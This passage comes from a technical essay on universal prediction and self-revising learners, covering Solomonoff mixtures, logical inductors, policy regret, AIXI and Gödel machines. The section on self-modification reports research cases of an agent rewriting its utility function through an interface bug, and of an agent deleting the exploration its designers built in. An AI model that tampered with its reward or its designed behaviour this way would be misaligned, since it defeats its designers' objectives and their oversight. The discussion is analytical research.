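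The mixtures for different machines agree in the long run because they give probability zero to the same events. Computable measures can differ on which events have probability zero. A computable measure gives probability zero to its own infinite diagonal sequence, since each further symbol at least halves the probability of the sequence so far, but another computable measure can give that infinite sequence positive probability.

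Neth's example is the coin, whose diagonal sequence is all 0s. A second predictor could start with a weight of 1/2 on the coin and 1/2 on the hypothesis that every bit will be 0. After ten 0s, it assigns a probability of more than 0.999 to all later bits being 0. The coin assigns that event probability zero, however many 0s arrive. With the delayed machine from the previous example, either predictor would count as an approximation to M.

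Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart about such cases. If one measure gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first also gives positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence. Here the second predictor initially gives that disagreement a probability of 1/2.

The approximations would come to agree if we accepted only those that give probability zero to the same events. But each must rule out its own diagonal sequence, so all of them would rule out some of the same computable sequences before seeing any data. Neth objects that Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid assumptions about the world that go beyond computability.

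One might also say that a reasoner's real probabilities are M's and that a computable approximation is only a tool for reporting them, so it doesn't matter if two approximations differ. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if a reasoner could have M's probabilities. He doubts that a person or a machine can, because it seems plausible that anything physical can represent and act on only computable probabilities. He leaves open what exactly makes it true that someone has one set of probabilities rather than another.

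The dilemma does not affect the dominance inequality, which compares M with a learner on every sequence and does not require anyone to adopt M. It matters for the further claim that approximating M could replace a theory of self-revision. Suppose a learner tries to approximate M by revising itself. It starts with a limit of a thousand steps per program, and after every bit it rewrites its code to double the limit. The limit eventually exceeds any fixed number of steps, but the learner is still a single computable predictor with its own diagonal sequence. Two such learners built for different reference machines could receive the same bits forever without their predictions ever converging.

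## Learners that take in outside hypotheses or extra computing time

The dominance argument applies to a learner only if its starting program and the observed bits together determine every forecast. Humans don't obviously meet this condition. A scientist hears new hypotheses from colleagues, and a mathematician with no new data can change a forecast by thinking longer.

### Putnam's method

Putnam thought a method that accepts hypotheses as people propose them could be computable and still detect every computable pattern. In Sterkenburg's account, the method keeps a list of hypotheses in the order people propose them. Each hypothesis is a program that specifies every bit of the sequence. Before each bit, the method predicts with the first hypothesis on the list that agrees with all the bits so far.

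Suppose the sequence has a 1 at every prime-numbered position and a 0 everywhere else, so that it begins 011010100.

| Hypothesis | When someone proposes it | Its first wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit is 0 | Before the first bit | Position 2 |
| A 0, then endless 1s | After position 2 | Position 4 |
| 1s at position 2 and at every odd position from 3 onwards | After position 4 | Position 9 |
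| 1s at the prime positions | After position 9 | None |

The method makes three errors in total. Once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, the method makes at most one more error for each false hypothesis ahead of the true one on the list, because it drops a hypothesis that errs. So if anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually stop making errors.

A computer can easily follow these rules, as long as someone supplies the list. Carnap's degree of confirmation depends only on the observed facts. Putnam thought it implausible that any rule could get from past observations to the best prediction without using theories, and he wrote of "the indispensability of theories as instruments of prediction".

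### Where the proposals come from

Whether the method escapes the dominance argument depends on what produces the proposals. Suppose a program computes them from the bits observed so far. That program and Putnam's rules then form one computable predictor, just like a learner that writes its own prediction rules. The universal mixture M contains this predictor, and the predictor has a diagonal sequence on which it is always wrong. The method would settle on the law behind that sequence if the program ever proposed it, so the program never proposes that law.

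Putnam's method makes definite predictions, so under log loss a single wrong one would give infinite loss. We can avoid this by giving the predicted bit at position t a probability of 1 − 1/(t + 1)². On the prime sequence, the correct predictions then add less than one bit of loss in total, and the three errors add 3.2, 4.6 and 6.6 bits, so the total always stays below 15.5 bits. M's total loss is at most that much plus the length of a program for the whole system, including the part that makes the proposals.

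M would learn the prime sequence without any proposals, because its pool already contains every computable law. Proposals therefore cannot lead Putnam's method to a computable law that M would miss. But an early proposal, like useful facts built into a program, can help the method avoid much of the loss that M may incur while learning the law.

The other possibility is that no program could compute the proposals from the history. Sterkenburg points out that this is true of any stream containing all the computable hypotheses, because no program can list exactly those hypotheses. To meet both of his requirements, Putnam has to treat the stream as an oracle outside the method.

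Outside proposals can also save much more than a constant. Suppose the bits are fair coin tosses, and an assistant knows each batch of 1,000 tosses in advance. Before each batch, the assistant proposes a hypothesis that lists the tosses up to the end of the batch and then predicts endless 0s. Putnam's method makes about one error per batch, when the previous hypothesis fails. M errs on about half the tosses and loses about 1,000 bits per batch, so no constant bounds the difference.

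### A mixture that receives the same input

M did badly there because it never received the assistant's proposals. A fairer comparison gives both sides the same input. Let s stand for everything that arrives from outside, with one item (possibly empty) before each bit. A predictor with side input is a function from the bits and the items so far to probabilities for the next bit. Multiplying its probabilities along a string x gives P(x‖s), the probability of x when the outside input is s. We can then take a weighted sum over all such predictors that a program can approximate from below, and the usual step of striking out all the other terms gives

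M(x‖s) ≥ w · P(x‖s) for every string x and every input s,

where w is the weight of P. The new mixture's regret relative to any learner in the pool is therefore at most −log w, whatever people propose and whatever their reasons. For example, suppose an assistant suggests the next toss each time and is right 90% of the time. A short program that gives probability 0.9 to each suggestion loses about 469 bits over 1,000 tosses. The conditional mixture loses at most a constant more, while M, without the suggestions, loses about 1,000.

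Theorists who study artificial agents already use a mixture of this form. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a "universal chronological semimeasure", a mixture that takes an agent's actions as outside input and predicts what the agent observes after each one. "Chronological" means that each prediction can depend only on input that has already arrived.

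Running M on one long sequence of alternating proposals and bits, and keeping only its forecasts of the bits, can't replace this construction, because the guarantee would then cover the total loss on proposals and bits together. Good forecasts of the proposals could offset poor forecasts of the bits, which is the same weakness that arose when M had to label films. The 2025 paper identifies a related obstacle. Every chronological semimeasure comes from some ordinary semimeasure over the combined sequence, but this apparently stops being true if both must be lower semicomputable, so the conditional mixture needs its own pool.

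The conditional mixture is not computable either, because the diagonal argument used for M applies to it unchanged when the outside items are all empty.

### Why only Putnam's method should get help

The philosophers Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour asked in 1994 why Putnam's method should have access to a powerful oracle if Carnap's methods do not. Sterkenburg adds that Putnam would need the process of inventing hypotheses to be uncomputable, and it is unclear how anyone could know that it is.

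Kelly and colleagues considered a defence of Putnam that treats his method as a recipe for building learners, with a different learner for each built-in list of hypotheses. For every computable hypothesis, the recipe yields a computable learner that will settle on it if it is true. On this defence, committing to the recipe does not limit what scientists can achieve.

This defence did not convince them, because Putnam rejected each of Carnap's computable measures for missing some law, and every computable learner built from Putnam's own recipe also misses some law. Sterkenburg's more basic objection is that ordinary Bayesian mixing is a recipe of the same kind. For every computable hypothesis, there is a computable mixture that includes it, and if the hypothesis is true, the mixture's forecasts converge on it. The starting weights can also favour simpler hypotheses, as Putnam wanted a refined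 version of his method to do.

I think the objection succeeds against Putnam's claim that measures have a special defect. Both approaches miss some laws when their list of hypotheses is built in, and both can use a list supplied from outside. But the textbook Bayesian method fixes its hypotheses before the first bit of data, so it has no rule for handling one that somebody thinks of halfway through.

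### Adding a hypothesis halfway

In *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn give rules for adding new hypotheses to a learner they call an open-minded Bayesian. This learner reserves some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that every theory on the current list is false, which makes no definite predictions. When someone states a new hypothesis, the learner gives it part of the catch-all's probability and keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. Evidence that arrived earlier can count in favour of the new hypothesis.

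Suppose a learner starts with probability 0.4 on the coin, 0.4 on the repeater and 0.2 on the catch-all, and then observes 01010101. Someone proposes rule S, under which each bit differs from the previous one with probability 3/4. The learner assigns S half of the catch-all's starting probability, or 0.1.

| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Probability of the eight bits | Share after the addition, leaving out the catch-all |
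|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.4 | 1/256 | 19% |
| Repeater | 0.4 | 1/32768 | 0.1% |
| Rule S | 0.1 | 2187/32768 | 81% |

The coin is 128 times as probable as the repeater both before and after the addition. Rule S immediately becomes the most probable hypothesis, although it has not yet forecast any bits.

Sterkenburg and Rianne de Heide show in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) that this scheme loses the usual guarantee of converging to a true hypothesis in the pool. Giving a new hypothesis credit for old evidence can prevent convergence, because people can tailor the hypothesis to the bits they have already seen.

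A fair coin illustrates the danger. Let the learner start with half its weight on the fair coin, the true hypothesis, and half on the catch-all. After every toss, someone proposes a hypothesis that gives probability 1 to all the tosses so far and 0.9 to a 0 on each later toss. The kth proposal gets a starting weight of 1/(2k(k + 1)), so the catch-all never runs out. After 20 tosses, the newest proposal has a starting weight of only 1/840, but the coin hypothesis gives the observed tosses a probability of about one in a million, so the proposal ends up with some 2,500 times the coin's weight. From then on, the learner forecasts 0 with a probability close to 0.9 and loses about 1.74 bits per toss on average, while the coin hypothesis loses 1.

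Sterkenburg and de Heide offer a forward-looking version of open-minded Bayesianism that preserves a form of the guarantee. The following rule is similar in spirit because it gives a newcomer no credit for bits that arrived before it. The coin starts with all the weight, and the kth newcomer takes a fraction 1/(k + 1)² of the total weight when it arrives. The weights of all older hypotheses shrink in proportion, and ordinary updating resumes. These fractions are so small that all the newcomers together can at most halve the coin's weight. The learner's total loss therefore exceeds the coin's by at most one bit on every sequence, whatever hypotheses people propose.

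The rule also limits the learner's loss when a new hypothesis predicts well. From the moment the kth hypothesis arrives, the learner's loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most log((k + 1)(k + 2)) bits. For the tenth hypothesis, this is about 7 bits, even if the hypothesis is a program a million bits long, for which M's bound is about a million bits. An open-minded learner can therefore gain a lot from a good suggestion, and a computer can run the learner as long as the suggestions keep coming. Its advantage over the conditional mixture is still at most a constant, because the mixture receives the same suggestions and contains the learner's short program.

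### Computing longer on the same data

Someone who wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 can find out by calculating, without new observations. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of doubt, because it requires at least as much confidence in a statement's consequences as in the statement itself. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian would already be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

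*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them day by day. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 0.75. A separate, slower process publishes theorems as it proves them. The traders are strategies that respond to the history of prices, and a program must be able to write out each day's strategy in time that grows only polynomially with the number of days.

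Suppose the market keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, across all outcomes that the published theorems have not yet ruled out, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

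"Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that produces a logical inductor. Each day the algorithm adds up the orders of a growing collection of traders, each with a positive weight and a budget, and searches for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. The proof that the algorithm works resembles the dominance argument. The combined portfolio includes a fixed fraction of every trader's holdings, so if any one trader could exploit the market, the combination could too.

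A logical inductor's prices converge. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability.

### What the limiting beliefs can do

To turn these prices into a sequence predictor, Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which the axioms say nothing. Each symbol stands for the claim that the corresponding bit is a 1. Let P∞(x) be the limiting price of the sentence that describes the string x. For 01101, this is the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅". Two theorems relate P∞ to a universal mixture M:

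- There is a positive constant C such that P∞(x) > C · M(x) for every string x.
- For every positive constant C, there is some string x such that P∞(x) > C · M(x).

The first theorem shows that P∞'s loss exceeds M's by at most log(1/C) bits on any string. The second shows that M's loss can exceed P∞'s by arbitrarily many bits.

The proof of the second theorem uses sequences whose nth bit gives an answer, true or false, for the nth sentence of arithmetic in some fixed numbering. A string of n bits is admissible if it contradicts nothing provable from the usual axioms in n steps. No program can print an endless admissible sequence, and even a program that uses coin tosses has zero probability of doing so. M's total probability for the admissible strings of length n must therefore shrink towards zero as n grows. Otherwise, because a program can approximate M from below, it could use M to generate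 an endless admissible sequence with positive probability.

The limiting prices don't shrink in this way. If the axioms cannot refute a sentence, its limiting price stays above zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share for at most 50 cents when the price falls below 1/2, another for at most 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price fell to zero, the trader would collect endlessly many shares, each of which might still turn out to be worth $1, and would exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this result to endless lists of sentences that are consistent with the axioms, so P∞ gives the admissible strings of every length a total probability above some fixed positive number. If that number is 1/1,000 and M's total for some length is below one in a million, then P∞ gives at least one admissible string of that length over 1,000 times the probability that M does. M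 loses about 10 bits more on that string, and the gap can grow without bound as the strings get longer.

### Why this does not refute the dominance argument

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes logical inductors as computable approximations to a distribution, P∞, that dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, including M. This dominance is a property of P∞ rather than of the programs that approximate it. The values of P∞ are limit-computable, but no program can approximate them from below, so P∞ lies outside M's pool and M's guarantee does not apply to it.

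The daily prices are computable, but a forecaster has to commit to a number before the next bit arrives. Suppose we forecast the nth bit with the prices from day 1,000n, normalized so that the probabilities of the two possible bits sum to one. This procedure is a computable predictor, as it would be with any other computable schedule, so the dominance bound and the diagonal argument both apply to it. In the theorems about P∞, we instead fix a string and then let the number of days go to infinity.

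The definition of a logical inductor doesn't guarantee anything about a particular day either. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we could set every price to zero on the 23rd day, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. On early days, the prices can also violate basic laws of probability. In one of their examples, the price of "A and B" on day 17 is 12 cents while the price of B alone is 1 cent, so dividing the first price by the second would give A a probability of 1,200% conditional on B.

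Waiting until the prices have settled does not work either, because no program can calculate how long to wait. If one could, it could also calculate P∞ for every string to any accuracy. P∞ would then be a computable measure that dominates all computable measures, which Putnam's argument rules out. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for theorems. If a program could calculate an upper bound on how long a theorem's price takes to rise close to $1 and stay there, it could decide which sentences have proofs, and no program can do that for a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic.

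For sequences that a program can print, extra calculation gives a learner no lasting advantage over M. M's forecasts of the digits of π converge to certainty. If no fast method predicts distant digits of π, a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 10% to one of them being a 7, and corrects that probability only once it has had time to compute the digit. More computing time lets the inductor match a forecast that M would have made at once, though no computer can run M.

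If the learner's own program determines how long it computes, the starting program and the history still fix every forecast, so the original dominance argument applies. If a person or an outside clock sets the computing time, two copies with the same history can issue different forecasts. The computing time is then side input, like a proposed hypothesis, and can carry information about the bits. For example, an assistant who knows the next toss could reveal it by asking for the forecast after an even number of days for a 0 and an odd number for a 1.

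## When the learner affects what it observes

A published forecast can change the event it is about. If a respected analyst says a bank will probably fail, its customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The dominance inequality still holds when the bits depend on the forecasts, because it holds for every string. On the bits that occur, the universal mixture M loses at most a constant more than a self-revising learner. But M's forecasts influenced which bits occurred. If the learner had issued the forecasts instead, different bits might have occurred, and the inequality does not limit how much less the learner would have lost on them than M lost on the actual bits.

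### One forecast, a thousand bits

Suppose a source always starts with a 0. If the forecaster's first probability for a 1 was above 1/2, every later bit is a fair coin toss. Otherwise, every later bit is a 0.

Laplace's rule is a simple predictor. After n bits, of which k were 1s, it gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. Its first forecast is exactly 1/2, so it receives only 0s. It gives these 0s probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which multiply to 1/1,001 over 1,000 rounds, a total loss of about 10 bits.

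A mixture could put a weight of 0.98 on Laplace's rule and 0.02 on a predictor that is certain every bit will be a 1. Its first forecast would be 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51. The first bit eliminates the second predictor, so the mixture makes the same forecasts as Laplace's rule from then on. But by then the source has switched to coin tosses, and no predictor can expect to lose less than one bit per toss.

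| Predictor | Who issued the forecasts | Average loss over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Laplace's rule | 10 bits |
| Mixture | The mixture | 1,004 bits |
| Laplace's rule | The mixture | 1,004 bits |

The mixture's regret relative to Laplace's rule stays at 0.03 bits from the first round on. Its policy regret is its loss minus the loss Laplace's rule would have had if it had been used instead. This is about 994 bits after 1,000 rounds and grows by about one bit with each further round.

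Whether M gets the coin tosses depends on the reference machine, but a small change to the source ensures that every universal mixture gets them. The changed source switches to coin tosses if the forecaster gives *either* value of the first bit a probability below 1/2. M's probabilities for a first 0 and a first 1 sum to less than 1, so at least one of them is below 1/2. M therefore always gets the coin tosses, while Laplace's rule still gets the 0s. Nothing a learner does after the first round brings the 0s back, so revising the forecasting method later does not help.

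### Comparing a player with the road not taken

Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced the term "policy regret" in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). They study a player who repeatedly picks an action and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, set by an adversary that may take the player's earlier actions into account. Ordinary regret then compares the player with an impossible alternative, someone who plays different actions while the adversary keeps reacting to the original ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

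A player can even keep ordinary regret low by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose one action causes the adversary to assign the maximum loss to every choice in the next round. A player who always takes that action suffers the maximum loss in every round after the first. Every alternative is scored on the same losses and does just as badly in those rounds, so the player's regret stays constant.

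Arora and colleagues prove that no player can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof is similar to the coin-toss example. Suppose the player's first action is y with probability p. The adversary assigns a loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was y, and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the player's expected loss is about pT, while someone who always played a different action would have lost nothing. The player's ordinary regret is zero, because every action has the same loss within each round. The theorem covers every player, including one that rewrites its own rules.

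A guarantee is possible if the adversary reacts only to the player's last few actions. The player divides the rounds into blocks, repeats a single action throughout each block, and treats the block's average loss as one observation. Only the first few rounds of a block then depend on what the player did in the previous one. Arora and colleagues apply this to EXP3, a standard algorithm for players who see only the loss of the action they chose. With two actions, blocks of 100 rounds and an adversary that reacts to one earlier action, their bound on policy regret over a million rounds is about 41,000. The player's average loss per round is therefore at most about 0.04 higher than if they had always played the best constant action. This method doesn't apply to the sources in the coin-toss example, because their behavior always depends on the first forecast.

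### An agent that never explores

Most work on learners that influence their observations concerns agents that choose actions, rather than forecasters whose forecasts have side effects. The best-known theoretical model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In each round, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a function from histories to actions. AIXI's pool contains every environment for which a program can approximate from below the probabilities of observations and rewards given the actions. A universal mixture of these environments, usually written ξ, works like the conditional mixture for outside proposals, with the agent's actions as the outside input. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards under ξ, giving later rewards less weight.

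Dominance still helps AIXI predict. As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of the policy's future rewards converges to the true value. But it doesn't observe the results of actions it never takes.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage this can do. They start with any universal mixture ξ and any computable policy, however poor. They then define an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Their new mixture gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a small weight of ε/2. It is also universal, because it contains everything that ξ contains.

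Suppose AIXI chooses between two levers, the policy is "always pull the left one", and ε is 0.01. While AIXI pulls the left lever, the punishing environment and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, and the punishing environment keeps about 99% of the weight. The expected value of pulling the right lever, on a scale from 0 to 1, is therefore less than 0.01. As long as ξ predicts a value above 0.01 for the left lever, AIXI never tries the right one, even if the left lever gives a reward of 0.02 each time and the right one would give 1.

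Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and it is nearly harmless for prediction. Whatever the actions, the new mixture assigns every sequence of observations and rewards at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ does, so its log loss exceeds ξ's by at most about 7.6 bits. In passive prediction, changing the reference machine adds at most a constant to log loss. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's rewards have no comparable bound, because a difference of a few bits at the start can determine which observations the agent ever gets.

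The same construction can make AIXI a bad predictor when it is rewarded for predicting. Suppose it gets 1 for each correct guess of the next bit, and the dogmatic policy is right only on every third bit. AIXI then averages a reward of 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. AIXI does succeed if it maximizes only its next reward, because obeying the policy earns nothing on a bit the policy gets wrong, so disobeying can't reduce that reward.

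Other priors make agents fail in different ways. For an agent that cares only about its first m rounds, Leike and Hutter design a machine that reads m extra bits and reverses the agent's action in each round whose bit is 1. Averaging over all settings of these bits removes every connection between actions and rewards, so all policies look equally good to the agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, from taking any action.

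As with the mixture's expected errors in passive prediction, no rival can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment in its pool and better in one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, which makes it useless for comparing agents. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment leads both to the first point where they choose differently, then gives the policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever, so no rival can do at least as well as the policy in every environment.

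No agent can learn to do well in all computable environments. In one environment, going left in the first round leads to a reward of 1 forever and going right leads to 0 forever. In another, the outcomes are reversed. An agent has to choose before it has any evidence about which environment it is in, and it cannot undo a wrong choice. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of AIXI, therefore claims only limited optimality and states that no universal agent, including AIXI, can in general learn to match an agent that knows its environment from the start.

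Extra exploration solves part of the problem. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that sometimes acts only to learn. In every environment in the pool, its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero, whatever the reference machine. But the best achievable value is measured from the agent's current position, so an agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap where every action is equally bad. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it already predicts are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. I doubt this is a better guarantee than AIXI's for an agent that can be damaged.

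### Why an agent's own actions are not evidence

AIXI's mixture doesn't assign probabilities to actions. A learner could instead use programs that generate whole histories, including actions, much as a program for text can generate both sides of a conversation. Such a learner can learn by watching others, but it can also go wrong in a new way.

Suppose a prize is behind either a left or a right door, and a learner gives equal weight to two programs. In one, the prize is on the left and whoever is choosing goes left. In the other, the prize is on the right and whoever is choosing goes right. If the learner watches an informed expert go left, it should conclude that the prize is on the left. Now suppose the learner has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks one of the programs at random and follows it, which happens to mean going left. If it then treats its own choice as evidence,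 as it did the expert's, it becomes certain that it will find the prize, although the chance is still 1/2.

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) treats an agent's own actions as interventions, meaning that the agent sets them from outside the model and learns nothing from the actions themselves. After each round, the agent multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the new observation, given the history and the action. It leaves out the probability the program gave to the action.

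Ortega illustrates the point with two programs that agree about how the world responds and differ only in which actions they favour. Say one goes left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. With equal weights, the agent goes left half the time. If it goes left once and counts this as evidence, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and its chance of going left again rises to 0.82. After a second left it is about 0.89.

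The chance approaches 0.9 if the run continues, although there is no evidence from the world that favors either program. Under Ortega's rule, both weights stay at 1/2. A self-revising learner could make the same mistake by treating its own decision to adopt a new rule as a sign that the rule is good.

Ortega then asks how well an agent can learn to act by watching, without rewards. At certain points in the history, a coin toss determines whether the world demonstrates the next action or the agent has to supply it. To supply an action, the agent samples from its mixture's forecast of what the world would have demonstrated. On the demonstrated actions, dominance limits the total extra log loss of the mixture's forecasts to ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true program for the world. Since the toss doesn't depend on what the next action would be, the demonstrated cases are a fair sample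 of them all, and the bound carries over to the actions that the agent supplies.

If the world's program is 20 bits long and the coin is fair, the expected total divergence between the agent's choices and the world's is at most 13.9, however long the interaction lasts. If the agent has to act 90% of the time, the limit is nine times as high, about 125. The bound requires that the agent can't tell beforehand whether it will have to act. If it could, what it learns when watching might not apply when acting. The bound also compares choices only along the history that the agent's own actions produced, so it does not show that a demonstrator in charge throughout would have ended up in the same situations.

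### Rewriting code as a choice with consequences

A learner that can rewrite its code also has to compare futures, only one of which will happen. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, requires a proof for every such comparison. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that takes computing time into account. The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that switching to the new code at a stated time has higher expected utility than keeping the old code.

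Schmidhuber proves that any such rewrite is "globally optimal" if the axioms are consistent. Here this means that the machine should switch now rather than wait for an alternative, not that the new code is the best possible program. A machine that keeps its old code continues to search, so the proof that switching is better already takes into account every rewrite the machine might find later.

A Gödel machine could avoid the trap in the coin-toss example. Suppose it starts with the mixture whose first forecast is 0.51, its utility is minus its total log loss over 1,000 rounds, and one of its axioms describes the source. It can then prove, before issuing any forecast, that lowering the first one to 1/2 would cut its expected loss from about 1,004 bits to about 10. Without the axiom about the source, the machine has no such proof, and by the time it has observed any coin tosses, it is too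 late to avoid the trap.

M also includes this machine's forecasts, but M's bound holds for every sequence, so it doesn't help prove anything about which inputs will arrive.

Because it requires proofs, the machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, like the learner in Legg's theorem that adopts only proven rules. Finding a proof may also take a very long time. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs according to their prior probabilities, so if the program that finds the proof has a probability of 2^−20, the search takes about a million times as many steps as that program alone. Schmidhuber notes that this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, and that the machine can rewrite the searcher if it proves that doing so is worthwhile.

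In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask which agents have a reason to rewrite themselves. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function to use next. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, because a program that updates its estimates by a fixed learning rule follows one policy throughout. Self-modification can also be accidental, as when a Mars rover damages its computer by driving into a rock.

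Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways for an agent to value its future. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that a modified policy will choose differently.

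One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the unmodified agent earns 0.5 per round on average. After the replacement, its utility would no longer depend on how it plays, and from the next move on it would earn 0.05 per round by the original utility function.

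| Agent | Value of leaving the utility function alone | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.95 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may type the command or damage itself in some other way. The realistic agent does not change its utility function.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, in every situation that actually arises. An optimal agent would not adopt a policy that would act badly after some possible observation, because adopting it would have a lower expected value than keeping the old one. The agent may still change itself in harmless ways, for example to save computing time.

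For this result, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that modifications affect what it observes next only through its later moves. The second assumption excludes a learner that changes what its sensors record by overwriting the file it is running from. "Optimal" here means optimal according to the agent's current beliefs, which may be as misleading as a dogmatic prior. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent whose designers made it explore may remove the exploration from its own code, because exploring lowers its expected utility. It would then have no way to find out that its beliefs about the unexplored actions were wrong.

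### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI plans by working out the best action at every future step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of this planning with prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture over environments, as AIXI does, and also a mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own behaviour. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then act as the policy mixture predicts. This choice is at least as good as the predicted behaviour, and often slightly better. The policy mixture then updates on the action, so it learns to predict the improvement, and the next choice can improve on that.

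Self-AIXI uses its own actions as evidence only about its own policy. It keeps its beliefs about the environment in a separate mixture, so going left cannot by itself raise the probability it assigns to the prize being on the left.

Catt and colleagues prove that the value of Self-AIXI's behaviour converges in expectation to the value AIXI would achieve from the same history onwards. The proof needs two conditions beyond the usual assumption that the pool of environments contains the true one. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to its pool of policies. Self-AIXI chooses by comparing values that no program can calculate, so its policy probably lies outside the pool of computable policies, just as M lies outside the pool of computable measures. Adding the policy by hand isn't straightforward, because enlarging the pool changes the mixture, which may change the policy. Catt and colleagues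 leave it to future research to find which pools work.

The other condition concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. After each available action, the agent's later behaviour may fall short of the best possible by a different amount. On average, the largest of these shortfalls must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action the agent takes, where γ is the weight of each reward relative to the one before. The margin is therefore about 11% for γ = 0.9, and about 1% for a more patient agent with γ = 0.99. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases, but they do not prove it.

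In experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three test environments and equally well in two. Even a full proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI would not solve the problem of bad priors, because an agent that converges to a dogmatic AIXI becomes dogmatic too.

Catt and colleagues still treat the agent and its environment as separate. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) model the two together in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each hypothesis in their mixture describes a whole universe, including the agent and any other agents in it. The agent can then learn about its own future actions from its observations, and about other agents from its own actions.

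This conflicts with Ortega's rule. Suppose two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If a copy treats its choice as an intervention, the choice doesn't change its estimate of what the other copy will do, so defecting always looks better. If it takes its choice as evidence and expects the other copy to match it 90% of the time, cooperating has an expected value of 2.7 and defecting only 1.4. The prize example doesn't settle which treatment is right here, because a randomly chosen door has no connection with where the prize is, while the two copies' choices are connected by the program they share. Ortega's approach follows causal decision theory in counting only what an action causes, whereas Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential decision theory, which also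 counts what an action indicates.

Meulemans and colleagues' main result about behaviour assumes that the pool contains the true universe, a condition known as a grain of truth. The agents' predictions then converge to the true probabilities of what happens, and their policies converge, up to a small error, to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs about the universe and about its similarity to the others. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that no agent takes.

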